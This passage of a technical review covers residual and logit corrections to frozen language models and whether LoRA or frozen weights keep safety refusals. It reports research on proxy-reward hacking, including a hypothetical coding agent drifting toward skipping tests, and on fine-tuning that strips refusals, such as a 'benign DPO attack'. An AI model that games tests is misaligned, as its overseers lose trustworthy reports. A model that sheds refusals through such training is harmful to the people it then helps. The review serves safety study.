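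A limit can also fail when many small corrections point the same way, even without rare events or extreme rewards. Suppose a residual pushes a robot's gripper sideways by 1 mm at every step, well inside an action bound of 1 cm. If nothing corrects the error, the gripper is 10 cm off after 100 steps. If the base policy removes a tenth of the error at each step, the drift levels off at 1 cm. The action bound is the same in both cases, so an engineer cannot predict from the bound alone where the gripper will end up.

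Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, found the same problem in a simulator of patients with diabetes. The policy chose insulin doses, and its reward gave too much weight to the cost of insulin. A trained policy gave only slightly less insulin than the base policy at each step, but the shortfall accumulated, and typical glucose levels ended up far outside the healthy range.

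They recommend penalizing changes in which states a policy visits and which actions it takes there. They prove that no penalty based only on the usual measures of divergence between action distributions can guarantee an improvement in true reward. The proof uses a policy that can leave a good state and never return. Suppose the base policy leaves with probability 1% per step and the trained policy with probability 2%. The divergence is about 0.004 nats per step, but the average stay falls from 100 steps to 50.

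Their positive result concerns a proxy, a measured reward that stands in for the true one. Let r be the correlation between the two over the states and actions that the base visits. Then

true gain ≥ (1/r) · ( proxy gain − √( (1 − r²) · χ² ) ),

where both gains are relative to the base, in standard deviations of the respective reward under the base. The last quantity, the chi-squared divergence, is

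χ² = Σ (μ − μ₀)²/μ₀,

where μ and μ₀ are the shares of time that the new policy and the base spend in each combination of state and action. If r is 0.9, χ² is 1 and the proxy gain is 0.6, the true gain is at least 0.18. If r is only 0.5, the formula gives −0.53, and the true reward may have fallen.

Laidlaw and colleagues compared penalties in several simulators. The table shows each method's median true reward over five training runs, using the best penalty strength for that method. Higher numbers (closer to zero) are better.

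| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy, no further training | −2,280 | −12.26 | −72,600 |
| Proxy reward, no penalty | −57,380 | −29.57 | −599,000 |
| KL penalty on actions | −1,330 | −12.20 | −73,400 |
| χ² penalty on actions | −1,290 | −12.29 | −74,800 |
| χ² penalty on visited states and actions | −1,150 | −11.17 | −47,600 |
| Training on the true reward | −930 | −2.65 | −43,400 |

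Every penalty prevented the disasters in the second row. In the pandemic and glucose simulators, though, the action penalties left the true reward about where it started, and only the penalty on visited states and actions clearly improved it. The comparison somewhat overstates how well all the methods would do in practice, because finding the best penalty strength requires the true reward, which a designer would not normally have.

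For a chatbot that gives a single reply, the KL divergence over visited states equals the sum of the divergences over tokens, because the state is the text so far and only one sequence of tokens leads to any given text. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the two to differ when models hold long conversations or use tools, because the user or the tool then helps determine the next state. A coding agent that becomes slightly more willing to skip a test, for example, might take actions that look ordinary while its program becomes increasingly broken.

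Kwa and colleagues note that a KL penalty on visited states also fails when errors are heavy-tailed. A χ² penalty penalizes rare outcomes much more heavily. In the heavy-tailed example above, the KL divergence fell from 0.15 to 0.0003 nats, while χ² rose from about 100,000 to about 100 million. In a test on a language model, with a larger reward model standing in for the true reward, the median score was 16.94 with a χ² penalty and 16.81 with a KL penalty. The base model scored 16.37, and training without a penalty gave 9.16.

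The chi-squared guarantee requires the designer to know r, or at least a safe underestimate of it. Laidlaw and colleagues show that in some problems the guaranteed gain can never rise above zero, even though a better policy exists. In practice, they estimate the divergence with a trained network, so the computed penalty is approximate. The theorem protects the average true reward, so a model could become more helpful on most requests but lose a rare refusal, and the guarantee would still hold.

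## How are corrections attached to frozen language models?

A hard limit on the correction gives a guarantee, but few systems built for language models impose one. These systems differ in where the correction comes from, what data train it and how much compute it needs to run. These choices affect how much of the base model's behaviour remains.

### Borrowing the difference between two small models

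Proxy-tuning uses three models that share a vocabulary: a large base, a small tuned model, and the same small model before tuning. All three read the text so far, and the next-token probabilities are

p = softmax( z_large + a · (z_tuned − z_untuned) ),

where each z is a list of logits and a sets the strength of the correction. Liu and colleagues kept a at 1 in their main experiments. Nobody has to train the large model, and the small pair often exists already, because developers commonly release a model both before and after tuning.

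The formula resembles the one for the best policy under a KL penalty. The large model is the prior, and the small models' log-ratio replaces the reward divided by the penalty weight. Suppose tuning raises the small model's rate of refusing a hateful prompt from 10% to 90%, which adds 4.4 to its log-odds. If the large model refuses 5% of the time, the same addition raises its rate to 81%. Adding half as much raises it to 32%.

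Liu and colleagues corrected an untuned 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model with a pair of 7-billion-parameter models. On open-ended instructions, its win rate against a reference model rose from 3.7% to 88.0%, close to the official chat version's 90.4%. On arithmetic problems, its score rose only from 9.6% to 32.0%, compared with 51.8% for the chat version. Across five measures, the correction closed an average of 88% of the gap between the untuned model and the chat version. One truthfulness score exceeded the chat version's.

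The quality of the small pair limits the method. On a programming test, a corrected 13-billion-parameter model scored 65.7%, while the small tuned model scored 68.9% on its own.

The correction changed the base model's first choice of token at only 13.5% to 24.6% of positions, depending on the test, and mostly near the start of a reply. In the toxicity test, about three-quarters of token choices matched the base model's, yet the output went from mostly toxic to almost never toxic. The share of unchanged tokens is therefore a poor measure of preserved behaviour.

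Running three models one after another made generation about 2.4 times slower for the 13-billion-parameter base and 1.5 times slower for the larger one. A pilot version that ran them in parallel on three processors took about as long as a single tuned model.

A second restriction is that the models must share a vocabulary. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* removes this restriction. Its method finds every valid token sequence that could produce the text so far, groups the sequences by their next byte, and adds up the probabilities in each group. Models with different vocabularies can then be combined byte by byte, though generation is slower because most tokens contain several bytes.

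The base models in these experiments had no safety training. Proxy-tuning added good behavior to them, so the results show little about whether a correction for another purpose would preserve good behavior in a model that already has it.

### Learning a correction from preferences

Q-Adapter starts from a model that developers have already aligned. It applies residual Q-learning to pairs of replies, one preferred to the other. The corrected policy has the same form as before,

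π(a | s) ∝ exp( (Q(s, a) + w · ln π₀(a | s)) / b ),

with the base model as π₀ and the text so far as s. Li, Zhang and colleagues train Q without first building a reward model. Once the base and the two weights are fixed, each Q corresponds to exactly one reward function, so the preference data can train Q directly. The loss is

−ln σ( R(preferred) − R(rejected) ) + a penalty on large rewards,

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) and R is the total reward that Q implies for a reply.

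With no discounting and a value of zero after the last token, most of the terms in R cancel from one token to the next. What remains for a reply y to a prompt x is

R(y) = b · ln π(y | x) − w · ln π₀(y | x) + a constant for that prompt.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), a standard way to train on such pairs, uses the same expression with b and w equal. Q-Adapter sets b to 1 and w to 0.01, so the base model's probabilities have little effect. If one token is 99 times as likely as another under the base model, the w term multiplies the odds between them by only 1.05.

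The base influences the output mainly through Q, which Li, Zhang and colleagues compute with the same language model plus a LoRA. Q therefore starts as the base's own logits, and training changes it from there. Despite the name, Q is a complete adapted model, not a small addition to the base's output. Generating a token takes two passes through the network, one with the LoRA and one without. Training took about ten hours on four consumer graphics cards.

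The experiments adapted Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to preference data from four domains. The table gives the results for academic data. Replay is supervised tuning with some of the base model's replies mixed into the data, and PPO is reinforcement learning with a learned reward and a KL penalty. The last column gives the rate at which GPT-4o preferred each method's replies to the supervised model's, as a measure of how well the method learned the new preference.

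| Method | General knowledge (MMLU) | School mathematics (GSM8k) | Following instructions (IFEval) | Win rate against supervised tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 67.7 | 84.5 | 79.2 | – |
| Q-Adapter | 66.4 | 77.9 | 68.1 | 55.6% |
| Supervised tuning | 63.5 | 71.7 | 60.6 | – |
| Replay | 63.9 | 75.5 | 65.9 | 54.6% |
| DPO | 62.1 | 72.9 | 63.7 | 53.9% |
| PPO | 65.9 | 72.2 | 65.9 | 53.4% |

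Q-Adapter preserved the most performance on 19 of the 20 benchmark scores across the four domains and had the highest win rate in each domain. It therefore did not preserve more by learning less, which makes this comparison fairer than most.

Q-Adapter still lost between 8 and 12 points, depending on the domain, on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows explicit instructions such as writing more than 800 words or putting the reply in quotation marks. Following instructions is closer to a disposition than recalling facts is, and it declined much more than general knowledge did. Some of the loss may come from the style of the new data, since Q-Adapter's sample replies were noticeably short.

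Every method in the table trained a rank-8 LoRA and left the original weights frozen, so the differences between them must come from the training objective, the data or the way Q-Adapter combines the two outputs, not from freezing. Removing the penalty on large rewards lowered MMLU scores. The comparison includes no model with all its weights retrained, so it can't show whether freezing itself protects anything.

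In their one safety-related experiment, Li, Zhang and colleagues trained a model to be helpful, then adapted it to preferences for harmless replies. Q-Adapter did well on both qualities compared with supervised tuning. Replay did about as well as Q-Adapter, and DPO did less well. Larger values of w generally preserved more of the helpfulness, but training became unstable at w = 0.1. A developer worried about losing refusals would need the opposite test, in which a model already trained to be harmless is adapted to be more helpful.

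### Correction as importance sampling

Importance sampling draws examples from one distribution and reweights them to represent another. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Importance Sampling to Detach Alignment Modules from Large Language Models*, use the idea to separate alignment from the base. Their Residual Alignment Model multiplies the base's probability for an answer by that of a smaller language model q, the aligner:

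π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · q(y | x) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. In logarithms, the aligner's log-probability is the correction.

The training loss raises the aligner's probability of wanted answers and lowers its probability of the base's typical answers:

loss = −E_wanted[ ln q(y | x) ] + a · E_base[ ln q(y | x) ].

Here a is between 0 and 1, and the experiments tried values from 0.00001 to 0.1. For preference data, the rejected reply replaces the base's answer, so training does not require running the large model. When a is 1, this loss is, up to a constant, a lower bound on the loss that Liu, Liu and colleagues set out to minimise. Reducing a lower bound does not guarantee that the true loss falls, so the support for the method comes from its experimental results.

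The base model proposes several candidates for the next token, and the system picks one at random with weights given by the aligner. In general, this is not equivalent to the whole-answer formula, although the paper treats it as such. Suppose both models give the first tokens A and B a probability of 50% each. After A, both are certain of the next token, while after B, both split evenly between two tokens. Multiplying the two models' probabilities for each answer gives a total of 0.25 for answers starting with A and 0.125 for those starting with B, so the whole-answer formula starts with A two-thirds of the time. The token-by-token method starts with A half the time because it doesn't account for what follows each choice. Residual Q-learning includes those later consequences in its Q-function.

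The proposal step also restricts the aligner in a way that could matter for safety. The candidates come from nucleus sampling, which keeps only the most likely tokens up to a chosen share of the total probability. If that share is 95% and the base opens with a particular refusal token 99% of the time, that token is the only candidate, and no training of the aligner could change it. The same restriction prevents an aligner from repairing a base that never proposes a good token. Proxy-tuning has no such restriction. Liu, Liu and colleagues did not test the restriction as a safeguard.

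Before freezing each base model, they either fine-tuned it briefly so that it would end its replies properly or trained it on the preferred answers. They then paired an 8-billion-parameter base with a 1-billion-parameter aligner. They estimate that training the aligner took a quarter of the computation needed for supervised tuning of the whole base. Running both models adds about an eighth to the computation for each token.

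On a dataset of preferences for helpful and harmless replies, the aligner improved even a base model already trained with DPO. With GPT-4 as judge, the win rate rose from 73.1% to 79.9% for harmlessness and from 68.0% to 72.2% for helpfulness. The size of the benefit evidently depends on the judge, since with Qwen2.5 the gain in harmlessness was only 0.8 percentage points. Each test used 300 examples.

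### Rewriting the finished answer

Aligner, the system of Ji and colleagues, learns from triples of a question, an original answer and a corrected one. GPT-4, a Llama 2 model and human annotators wrote the corrections according to set principles, and left answers alone if they already complied. The loss is the ordinary one for supervised training,

loss = −E[ ln μ(y′ | y, x) ],

where μ is the reviser, y the original answer and y′ the corrected one. This loss is an upper bound on the loss of the combined system, apart from a constant, so reducing it does push the true loss down.

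The resources needed for training depend on the size of the reviser, not the base. Ji and colleagues estimate that training a 7-billion-parameter base with DPO takes 1.125 times the resources of training a 7-billion-parameter reviser, and that a 70-billion-parameter base takes 11.25 times. In use, however, the system has to write two answers, and the user sees nothing until the first is complete.

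One reviser can work with many base models, and Ji and colleagues tried theirs on 11. The 7-billion-parameter version improved harmlessness on two sets of questions by 47% and 71% for Alpaca-7B, which had no safety training. For Llama2-70B-Chat, which had a lot of safety training, the improvements were 2% and 4%, and helpfulness fell by 7% on one of the two sets.

The reviser also made overly cautious answers more helpful, adding information to some replies in which GPT-4 had refused to answer. A correction can therefore directly remove a refusal. Average harmlessness still improved, but the average could hide a few cases in which removing a refusal was dangerous.

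A reviser can also do badly on answers unlike those it trained on. Liu, Liu and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter Aligner on rejected replies from their preference data, then used it to revise the replies of their DPO-trained base. After revision, the base's win rate fell from 68.0% to 55.3% for helpfulness and from 73.1% to 70.1% for harmlessness. They attribute the drop to the mismatch between the rejected replies and the better ones the base wrote. The result comes from a rival group's version of Aligner with a very small reviser, but the mismatch is the same kind of problem that robots face when a correction takes them into unfamiliar states.

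A more recent design rewrites only some answers. Campbell, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *An Efficient and Modular Framework for Targeted Harm Mitigation in LLMs*, add a router and six correctors to one frozen model. The router checks each finished answer for profanity, sexual content, social bias, unethical behaviour, violence or other harm. If it finds one, the corrector trained for that type rewrites the answer. Otherwise, the system returns the original answer.

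The router and correctors are LoRAs that act only on tokens after a special activating phrase, so the system can reuse the base's stored computations for the earlier text. An ordinary LoRA would have to process the whole conversation again. Campbell and colleagues report that the router's F1 scores, which reflect both missed harms and false alarms, are above 80% across the six categories.

This router serves the same purpose as the gates that decide when a robot's residual may act. It leaves every answer it passes exactly as the frozen model wrote it, which none of the always-active corrections can guarantee. When it misses a harmful answer, that answer reaches the user, and when it raises a false alarm, an answer that was fine gets rewritten.

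### Correcting more and preserving less

The study that compares these options most directly is Kishore's, from September 2026. Its base is Gemma 4 E2B, a small open model with 35 layers. The correction reads h, the numbers that the last layer produces, and adds to the logits

c = g · W_up · GELU(W_down · h).

W_down compresses the 1,536 numbers in h to 128, GELU applies a simple nonlinear function to them, and W_up expands the result to one correction for each of 262,144 tokens. The learned factor g starts near zero.

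Training had two stages. In the first, the correction learned to write correct answers, with a penalty of 0.1 times the KL divergence of the base from the corrected model. In the second, it learned to prefer correct answers to the base's wrong ones, using a version of DPO with no term for the base's probabilities. The two stages together took about 25 minutes on a desktop-class Apple chip.

Kishore also trained a LoRA on the same data and tried adding a similar small correction to the activations at layer 7 instead of to the logits. The main test was a 60-question exam on facts, arithmetic and unstated goals, along with a reworded version that had 120 questions. MMLU tests general knowledge, and BoolQ tests reading comprehension.

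| Version | Exam | Reworded exam | MMLU | BoolQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen base | 11.7% | not measured | 62.5% | 72.0% |
| Logit correction | 53.3% | 43.3% | 62.5% | 72.0% |
| LoRA | 83.3% | 77.5% | 32.0% | 55.0% |
| Layer 7, first stage only | 50.0% | 55.8% | 4 of 6 questions | not reported |
| Layer 7, both stages | 50.0% | 55.0% | 13% | the same answer every time |

The LoRA's benchmark scores fell almost to the level of guessing, which is about 25% on MMLU and 50% on BoolQ. In a third test of eight questions, it answered none correctly, while the base model and the logit correction each answered six correctly.

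A frozen base alone does not explain why the logit correction's scores were unchanged. Kishore says that a frozen base has nothing to forget, but the base was also frozen under the LoRA, as the paper notes, and under the layer-7 correction. The layer-7 correction had only 1.6 million parameters, less than a twentieth of the logit correction's 34 million, yet its MMLU score after preference training was below chance, which suggests that the model had lost the ability to answer in the required form. Its exam score stayed at 50.0%, so testing only the trained task would have missed the damage.

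The correction's position in the network is a better explanation. A change at layer 7 passes through 27 more frozen layers, which were trained on different inputs, while a change to the logits passes through none. But position alone cannot explain the damage, because the layer-7 correction seemed harmless after the first stage of training. The damage appeared with the second stage, which was preference training with no penalty for moving away from the base model. The LoRA also went through this kind of training, and Kishore does not report its scores without it. Both collapses may therefore have been caused by combining a correction deep in the network with preference training that lacked this penalty.

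Kishore describes a KL penalty for the logit correction but not for the LoRA, so the methods may also have differed in the penalty, not only in where the correction was applied. Some evidence suggests that the penalty's strength mattered little for preservation, since the logit correction still scored 62.5% on MMLU when the penalty was ten times weaker. Its exam score dropped to 35.0%, but Kishore had also doubled the rank and quadrupled the preference training, and warns that any of the three changes could be responsible.

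Several other limits make the numbers less conclusive than they look:

- The reworded exam mostly added phrases such as "Can you answer" to the original questions, which were all in the training data, so neither exam tests whether a correction generalises.
- The benchmarks used 200 questions each. That is enough to establish the LoRA's large losses but not to rule out a small loss from the logit correction.
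- The damaged layer-7 model answered only 30 MMLU and 20 BoolQ questions in a single run, and Kishore no longer has the logs or the trained correction.
- The LoRA had 6.6 million parameters, about a fifth as many as the logit correction, and trained for more steps.

The unequal task gain remains the most serious problem. A fairer test would save LoRA checkpoints during training, find the one that got about 32 of the 60 questions right, and measure its MMLU score. If that score were still near 62.5%, the logit correction's advantage would disappear. If it had already fallen, the case for correcting at the logits would be much stronger.

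The logit correction did not catch up with more training. More than doubling the training steps left its exam score at 53.3%, and a version that read several layers reached only 40.0%, although both were single runs whose logs Kishore did not keep. Running the correction was also slow, at about one second per token, because the program reprocessed the whole text at every step. A better implementation could store the earlier computations, because the formula needs only h at the last position to predict the next token.

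These benchmarks measure a model's knowledge and reasoning, as do most of Q-Adapter's tests. Kishore did not test responses to harmful requests, calibration or willingness to admit ignorance. A model could keep its MMLU score and still refuse far fewer harmful requests. Multiple-choice tests score only the letter chosen, so a correction that learned to favour direct answers could leave every letter unchanged and still suppress the opening words of a refusal.

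## Does freezing the weights keep a model's refusals?

Freezing a language model's weights does not reliably keep its refusals. Most of the relevant experiments train a LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged. In several, the adapted model complies with more harmful requests than before, even though the training data were harmless. In others, it changes little or becomes safer. The results seem to depend more on the training data, the length of training and the safety test than on how many weights are trained.

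### Harmless data and weaker refusals

In 2023, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned two aligned models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat, on Alpaca and Dolly, two general collections of instructions and answers. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that both models then gave more harmful replies on average. It also describes a similar experiment with LoRA.

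Fraser and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on 14,624 examples from each collection, making five passes through the data and repeating every run with five random seeds. They left out safety-related questions. A classifier judged whether the models fulfilled each of 440 unsafe requests. Both models fulfilled a substantially larger share after training on either collection.

To separate the effect of the data from the effect of training itself, the Llama model answered the same questions and was then trained on its own answers. The share of fulfilled requests ended only slightly above the original model's, and on the Dolly questions it fell after the first epoch. The LoRA and the training procedure were the same as before, so most of the earlier damage must have come from the content or style of the answers used then.

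Training on harmless data does not always weaken refusals. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that ordinary LoRA training on harmless data raised a 3-billion-parameter Llama's refusal rate from 82% to 95%, and that an adapter designed to protect safety raised it to 99%. However, a correction deliberately trained on harmful answers can override nearly all of a model's refusals.

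Studies can reach different conclusions even when they train on the same harmless data. Several groups have trained LoRAs on GSM8K, which contains grade-school mathematics problems. *RefusalGuard* (2026) found that this substantially reduced the safety of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. But when Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained the same Llama model on GSM8K, its share of harmful replies rose only from 5.1% to 6.9%, and a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model's share fell from 27.0% to 8.5%. The groups used different training settings and safety tests, so there is no single figure for the effect of mathematics training on refusals.

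### Answers that train against a refusal

A recent theory tries to explain why some harmless data do much more damage than others. Aligned models sometimes refuse a harmless question because it resembles a dangerous one. Training on that question with an ordinary helpful answer pushes the model towards answering. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safety Offset Learning* that the model may learn this change too broadly and start to answer harmful requests as well.

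Training on an answer pushes its first token up more strongly if the model was going to refuse. The usual loss for each token is −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the token in the training answer, and training pushes that token's logit up with a strength of 1 − p. If the model was already going to answer and gives the first token a probability of 0.98, the push is 0.02. If it was going to refuse and gives that token a probability of 0.10, the push is 0.90, or 45 times as strong. Freezing the rest of the model does not weaken this push, which acts on whatever the developer is training, whether that is all the weights, a LoRA or a correction to the logits.

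Wang and colleagues tested the idea on three aligned models, using LoRA throughout. They compared training on ordinary harmless examples with training on harmless examples that the model had an unusually strong tendency to refuse. A content filter flagged none of the latter. Another language model then scored replies to harmful requests from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (explicit help). The table shows the average scores on one set of harmful requests after 300 training steps.

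| Model | Ordinary harmless data | Harmless data the model tended to refuse | Explicitly harmful data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.04 | 2.56 | 4.74 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.13 | 2.82 | 4.64 |
| Qwen3-4B | 1.00 | 2.08 | 4.59 |

Freezing the original weights did not protect the refusals here. The models had not simply broken down, either. After training on the second kind of data, the 8-billion-parameter Llama refused 3.5% of ordinary harmless instructions, up from 3.0%. Wang and colleagues did not check whether its answers to those instructions were still good.

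A second experiment varied how strongly the model initially refused, using four versions of the same 100 questions with the same answers. Before training, the model refused 6%, 18%, 49% and 88% of the questions in the four versions. After training, its average harm scores were 1.07, 1.62, 1.72 and 2.03. The scores rose with the initial refusal rate, though each version had only one run.

A high initial refusal rate on the training questions was not enough by itself to make the model lose its refusals. If the questions shared a surface feature that explained the refusals, the model could learn to ignore that feature and otherwise keep refusing. In two training sets with almost the same initial refusal rate, the model afterwards failed to refuse 5% of harmful requests when such a shortcut existed and 69% when it did not. This makes the damage hard to predict, and Wang and colleagues say they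 have no way to tell in advance whether a dataset offers a shortcut.

Wang and colleagues also tried to confirm that the direction of the change, from refusing to answering, caused the damage. They kept the questions but replaced the answers with refusals. The resulting models refused between 66.5% and 100% of ordinary harmless instructions, so they would have looked safe whether or not the theory was right. The researchers call this test unresolved.

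Ordinary Alpaca data did little harm in the experiment by Wang and colleagues but a lot in the one by Fraser and colleagues. The amount of training may explain part of the difference. Wang and colleagues trained each model for 300 steps of four examples, or 1,200 examples in total, while Fraser and colleagues trained for five epochs on 14,624 examples, or about 73,000 in total. The safety tests also differed, as the one Fraser and colleagues used includes milder requests, such as for unqualified medical or legal advice, which a model may start to answer long before it explains how to make a weapon.

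The theory suggests that ordinary datasets pose a limited risk, because they contain few questions that the model would refuse. The smaller Llama failed to refuse 15% of harmful requests when half of the 1,000 training examples looked harmful, and 94% when all of them did. But developers sometimes train against refusals on purpose, because needless refusals annoy users. *Few-Shot Truly Benign DPO Attack for Jailbreaking LLMs* (2026) reports that preference training of Llama-3.1-8B cut needless refusals from 8.8% to 0.4%, but raised the share of harmful requests that succeeded from 11% to 87%.

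### LoRA and full fine-tuning side by side

These results show that a LoRA can weaken refusals, but not whether full fine-tuning would have weakened them more. *Few-Shot Truly Benign DPO Attack for Jailbreaking LLMs* compares the two directly on Llama-3.1-8B. LoRA weakened refusals more, even though it trains far fewer parameters. With one set of harmless training data, harmful requests succeeded 63% of the time after full fine-tuning and 85% of the time after LoRA. The rates were 24% and 64% with a second set, and 4% and 10% with a third.

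This result comes from one model, and the data came from research into attacks, not from ordinary development, so it doesn't show that LoRA is generally worse for refusals. The two methods also tend to work best at different learning rates (the size of each training step), and a poor choice for one can look like a difference between the methods.

*Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) shows how this can happen. It used LoRA and full fine-tuning to train a classifier that labels prompts as safe or unsafe, with 15 random seeds for each method. The first comparison was inconclusive. After the learning rate was chosen separately for each method, LoRA's accuracy rose by 1.9 percentage points to 84.5% and full fine-tuning's fell by 0.6 points to 84.1%, and the two were equivalent to within one point. The experiment measured a classifier's accuracy, not whether a chatbot refuses, but comparisons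 of refusals also need a learning rate chosen separately for each method.

A fair test would also compare refusals under a logit correction, LoRA and full fine-tuning when all three reach the same task gain.

Each experiment described so far supplies only part of this. Kishore's included a logit correction but no harmful requests, and its versions learned very different amounts. The comparison on Llama-3.1-8B measured responses to harmful requests, but only for LoRA and full fine-tuning. Vishnubhotla and colleagues reported both task accuracy and harm. Their LoRA raised Llama-3.1-8B's score on science questions from 48% to 74%, while its share of harmful replies fell from 5.1% to 3.6%. But they trained no model with full fine-tuning, so it is unclear whether using LoRA explains these results.

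### Adding refusals to a capable model

The evidence for LoRA is better in the reverse case, where developers teach a model to refuse and want to keep its other abilities. In *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained three models on 4,000 jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals) paired with safe responses. The table shows their results for Llama-3.1-8B with ordinary supervised training.

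| Version | Successful jailbreaks | General knowledge (MMLU) | Mathematics (MATH-500) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 18.3% | 54.5% | 45.8% |
| Full fine-tuning on safety data | 0.05% | 9.3% | 32.6% |
| Full fine-tuning on safety and general data | 15.3% | 63.4% | 42.0% |
| LoRA on safety data | 0.45% | 53.5% | 45.6% |

LoRA stopped almost as many jailbreaks as full fine-tuning on the same data and kept nearly all of the model's abilities. Adding general data to full fine-tuning restored the MMLU score but removed most of the protection against jailbreaks.

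The MMLU score of 9.3%, well below the level of guessing, may largely reflect refusals to answer, and the model probably did not forget what it knew. Mou and colleagues read the outputs and found that models trained this way often refused harmless instructions. If refusals explain the low score, LoRA's main advantage was that it taught the model to refuse more selectively.

LoRA's advantage is less clear with DPO. On Qwen2.5-7B, full fine-tuning with DPO cut successful jailbreaks from 40% to 16% but lowered the mathematics score from 71.2% to 66.4%. LoRA kept the mathematics score at about 71% but cut jailbreaks only to 29%. Because the two methods reached different levels of safety, the results don't show how they would compare at the same level.

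Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, come closer to an equal comparison. They used LoRA and full fine-tuning to teach three reasoning models, with 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters, to refuse harmful requests. They tested the models after every epoch to compare how much reasoning ability each method lost at different levels of safety. Even with a rank of 1, LoRA reached about the same safety as full fine-tuning and kept reasoning scores close to those of the original models, with only slight drops in a few cases.

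They explain this by the number of directions involved. Earlier research suggests that refusal depends on only one or a few directions in a model's activations or weights. Full fine-tuning nevertheless changed most layers along the equivalent of 40 to 100 directions, many of which may have mattered for reasoning. In a simplified mathematical model, Xue and Mirzasoleiman find that

damage to the old ability ∝ excess rank / dimension of the old ability,

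where the excess rank is how far the LoRA's rank exceeds what the new task needs, and the dimension is roughly the number of independent directions that the old ability uses. LoRA should therefore work best when the new task is simple and the old ability is complex, as when a reasoning model learns to refuse.

A developer who wants to keep refusals while teaching mathematics has the opposite problem. The new task is complex and may need a high rank, while refusal is simple and therefore, according to the formula, easy to damage. If refusal used 2 directions and reasoning used 1,000, the same excess rank would do 500 times as much damage to refusal as to reasoning. These numbers are illustrative, and the formula comes from linear regression, not from a language model. But Xue and Mirzasoleiman warn against applying their result to fine-tuning a model that is already safe.

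In their own experiments, LoRA no longer worked well when they taught refusals to a model whose main ability was following instructions. They attributed this to the lower dimension of that ability. But Mou and colleagues' models were also trained to follow instructions and lost little with LoRA, so the dimension of the old ability may be only part of the explanation.

### Distance in behaviour

A rival view is that what a model keeps depends on how far its outputs move during training, not on which weights produce the movement. The main evidence comes from *RL's Razor*, which compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning. The experiments used dozens of versions of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, each trained on mathematics, science questions or the use of software tools. Among versions that did equally well on the new task, reinforcement learning left older abilities almost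 unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning eroded them.

Both methods changed the weights along every available direction, so a restriction on the weights could not explain the difference. The experimenters then looked for a better predictor of forgetting in a small image-recognition network that they could train many times. The KL divergence between the original and trained networks on the new task accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, while measures of how far the weights had moved accounted for 34% to 58%. In the language models, the KL divergence accounted for 71%.

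A further experiment tested whether smaller divergence from the original network causes less forgetting. In the image task, many sets of labels counted as correct, so it was possible to calculate the set that required the smallest divergence. Supervised training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. This is good evidence that staying close to the original behaviour helps, at least in a small network.

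Reinforcement learning tends to keep a model close to the original because it trains on answers the model itself produces. It can make some of those answers more likely and others less so, but it doesn't pull the model towards someone else's way of writing. Fraser and colleagues saw milder damage when they trained a model on its own answers, which fits this explanation.

*Retaining by Doing* also found that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than supervised training, and its tests of older abilities included two safety datasets. When Llama-3.1-8B learned a number puzzle, reinforcement learning raised its puzzle score by 60 percentage points and its average on the other tests by 0.5. Supervised training on a larger model's answers raised the puzzle score by 26 points and lowered the other average by 36. That average combines safety with mathematics and general knowledge, so it does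 not show how refusals changed.

In the same experiments, supervised training caused severe forgetting even when the model learned from its own correct answers, written before training. Having the current model write new answers at the start of each epoch largely prevented this. A KL penalty made little difference to forgetting in most of the reinforcement learning runs.

The correlation of 0.52 between divergence and forgetting in *Retaining by Doing* is much weaker than the relationship in *RL's Razor*. A straight line would account for about 27% of the variation (0.52 squared). One possible reason is that the correlation pools different tasks. A 1-billion-parameter Llama had a divergence of 1,255 after supervised training on the number puzzle and only 48 after similar training on general knowledge, but its other abilities fell by 24 points in the first case and 29 in the second. Pooling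 can't be the whole explanation, because on the general knowledge task alone, training on the model's own answers produced a smaller divergence but more forgetting than training on the larger model's answers.

Both projects measured divergence on the new task, and a set of mathematics problems contains nothing a model would refuse, so the measurement could miss a lost refusal. *RL's Razor* did not test refusals. A developer who cares about refusals could measure divergence on harmful requests.

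Cho and colleagues found that harmful replies became slightly less common on average after training with verifiable rewards and much more common after supervised training. This seems to support the same view, but the models had learned very different amounts. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 13.3% on a hard mathematics competition before this training and 16.7% after training with verifiable rewards, while the two supervised models built from it scored 53.3% and 60.0%. The model trained with verifiable rewards may have kept most of its safety training because so little about it had changed.

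Training with verifiable rewards did raise a smaller mathematics model's score on MATH-500 from 64% to 80%, while its share of harmful replies on the largest safety test fell from 63% to 53%. But that model refused few harmful requests before this training, so the experiments don't show whether a well-aligned model could learn as much as the supervised models did and still keep its refusals.

### When the test decides the verdict

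The apparent effect of fine-tuning on safety can depend on when the experimenters stop training. Vishnubhotla and colleagues tested four models after each of five epochs on tasks with checkable answers. Safety generally got worse during the first two epochs and then improved. Accuracy was usually highest at the end, so a developer would most likely use the final version. For the two 8-billion-parameter models, that version was about as safe as the original. A test after one epoch would have exaggerated the damage. The researchers do not know why safety recovers.

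Fraser and colleagues saw no such recovery. The share of unsafe requests that their models fulfilled stayed high or kept rising. This may be partly because they counted fulfilled requests, while the later study mainly counted replies that a classifier judged harmful. When Vishnubhotla and colleagues applied both measures to a 1-billion-parameter Llama trained on Alpaca, harmful replies fell between the first and last epochs while fulfilled requests rose.

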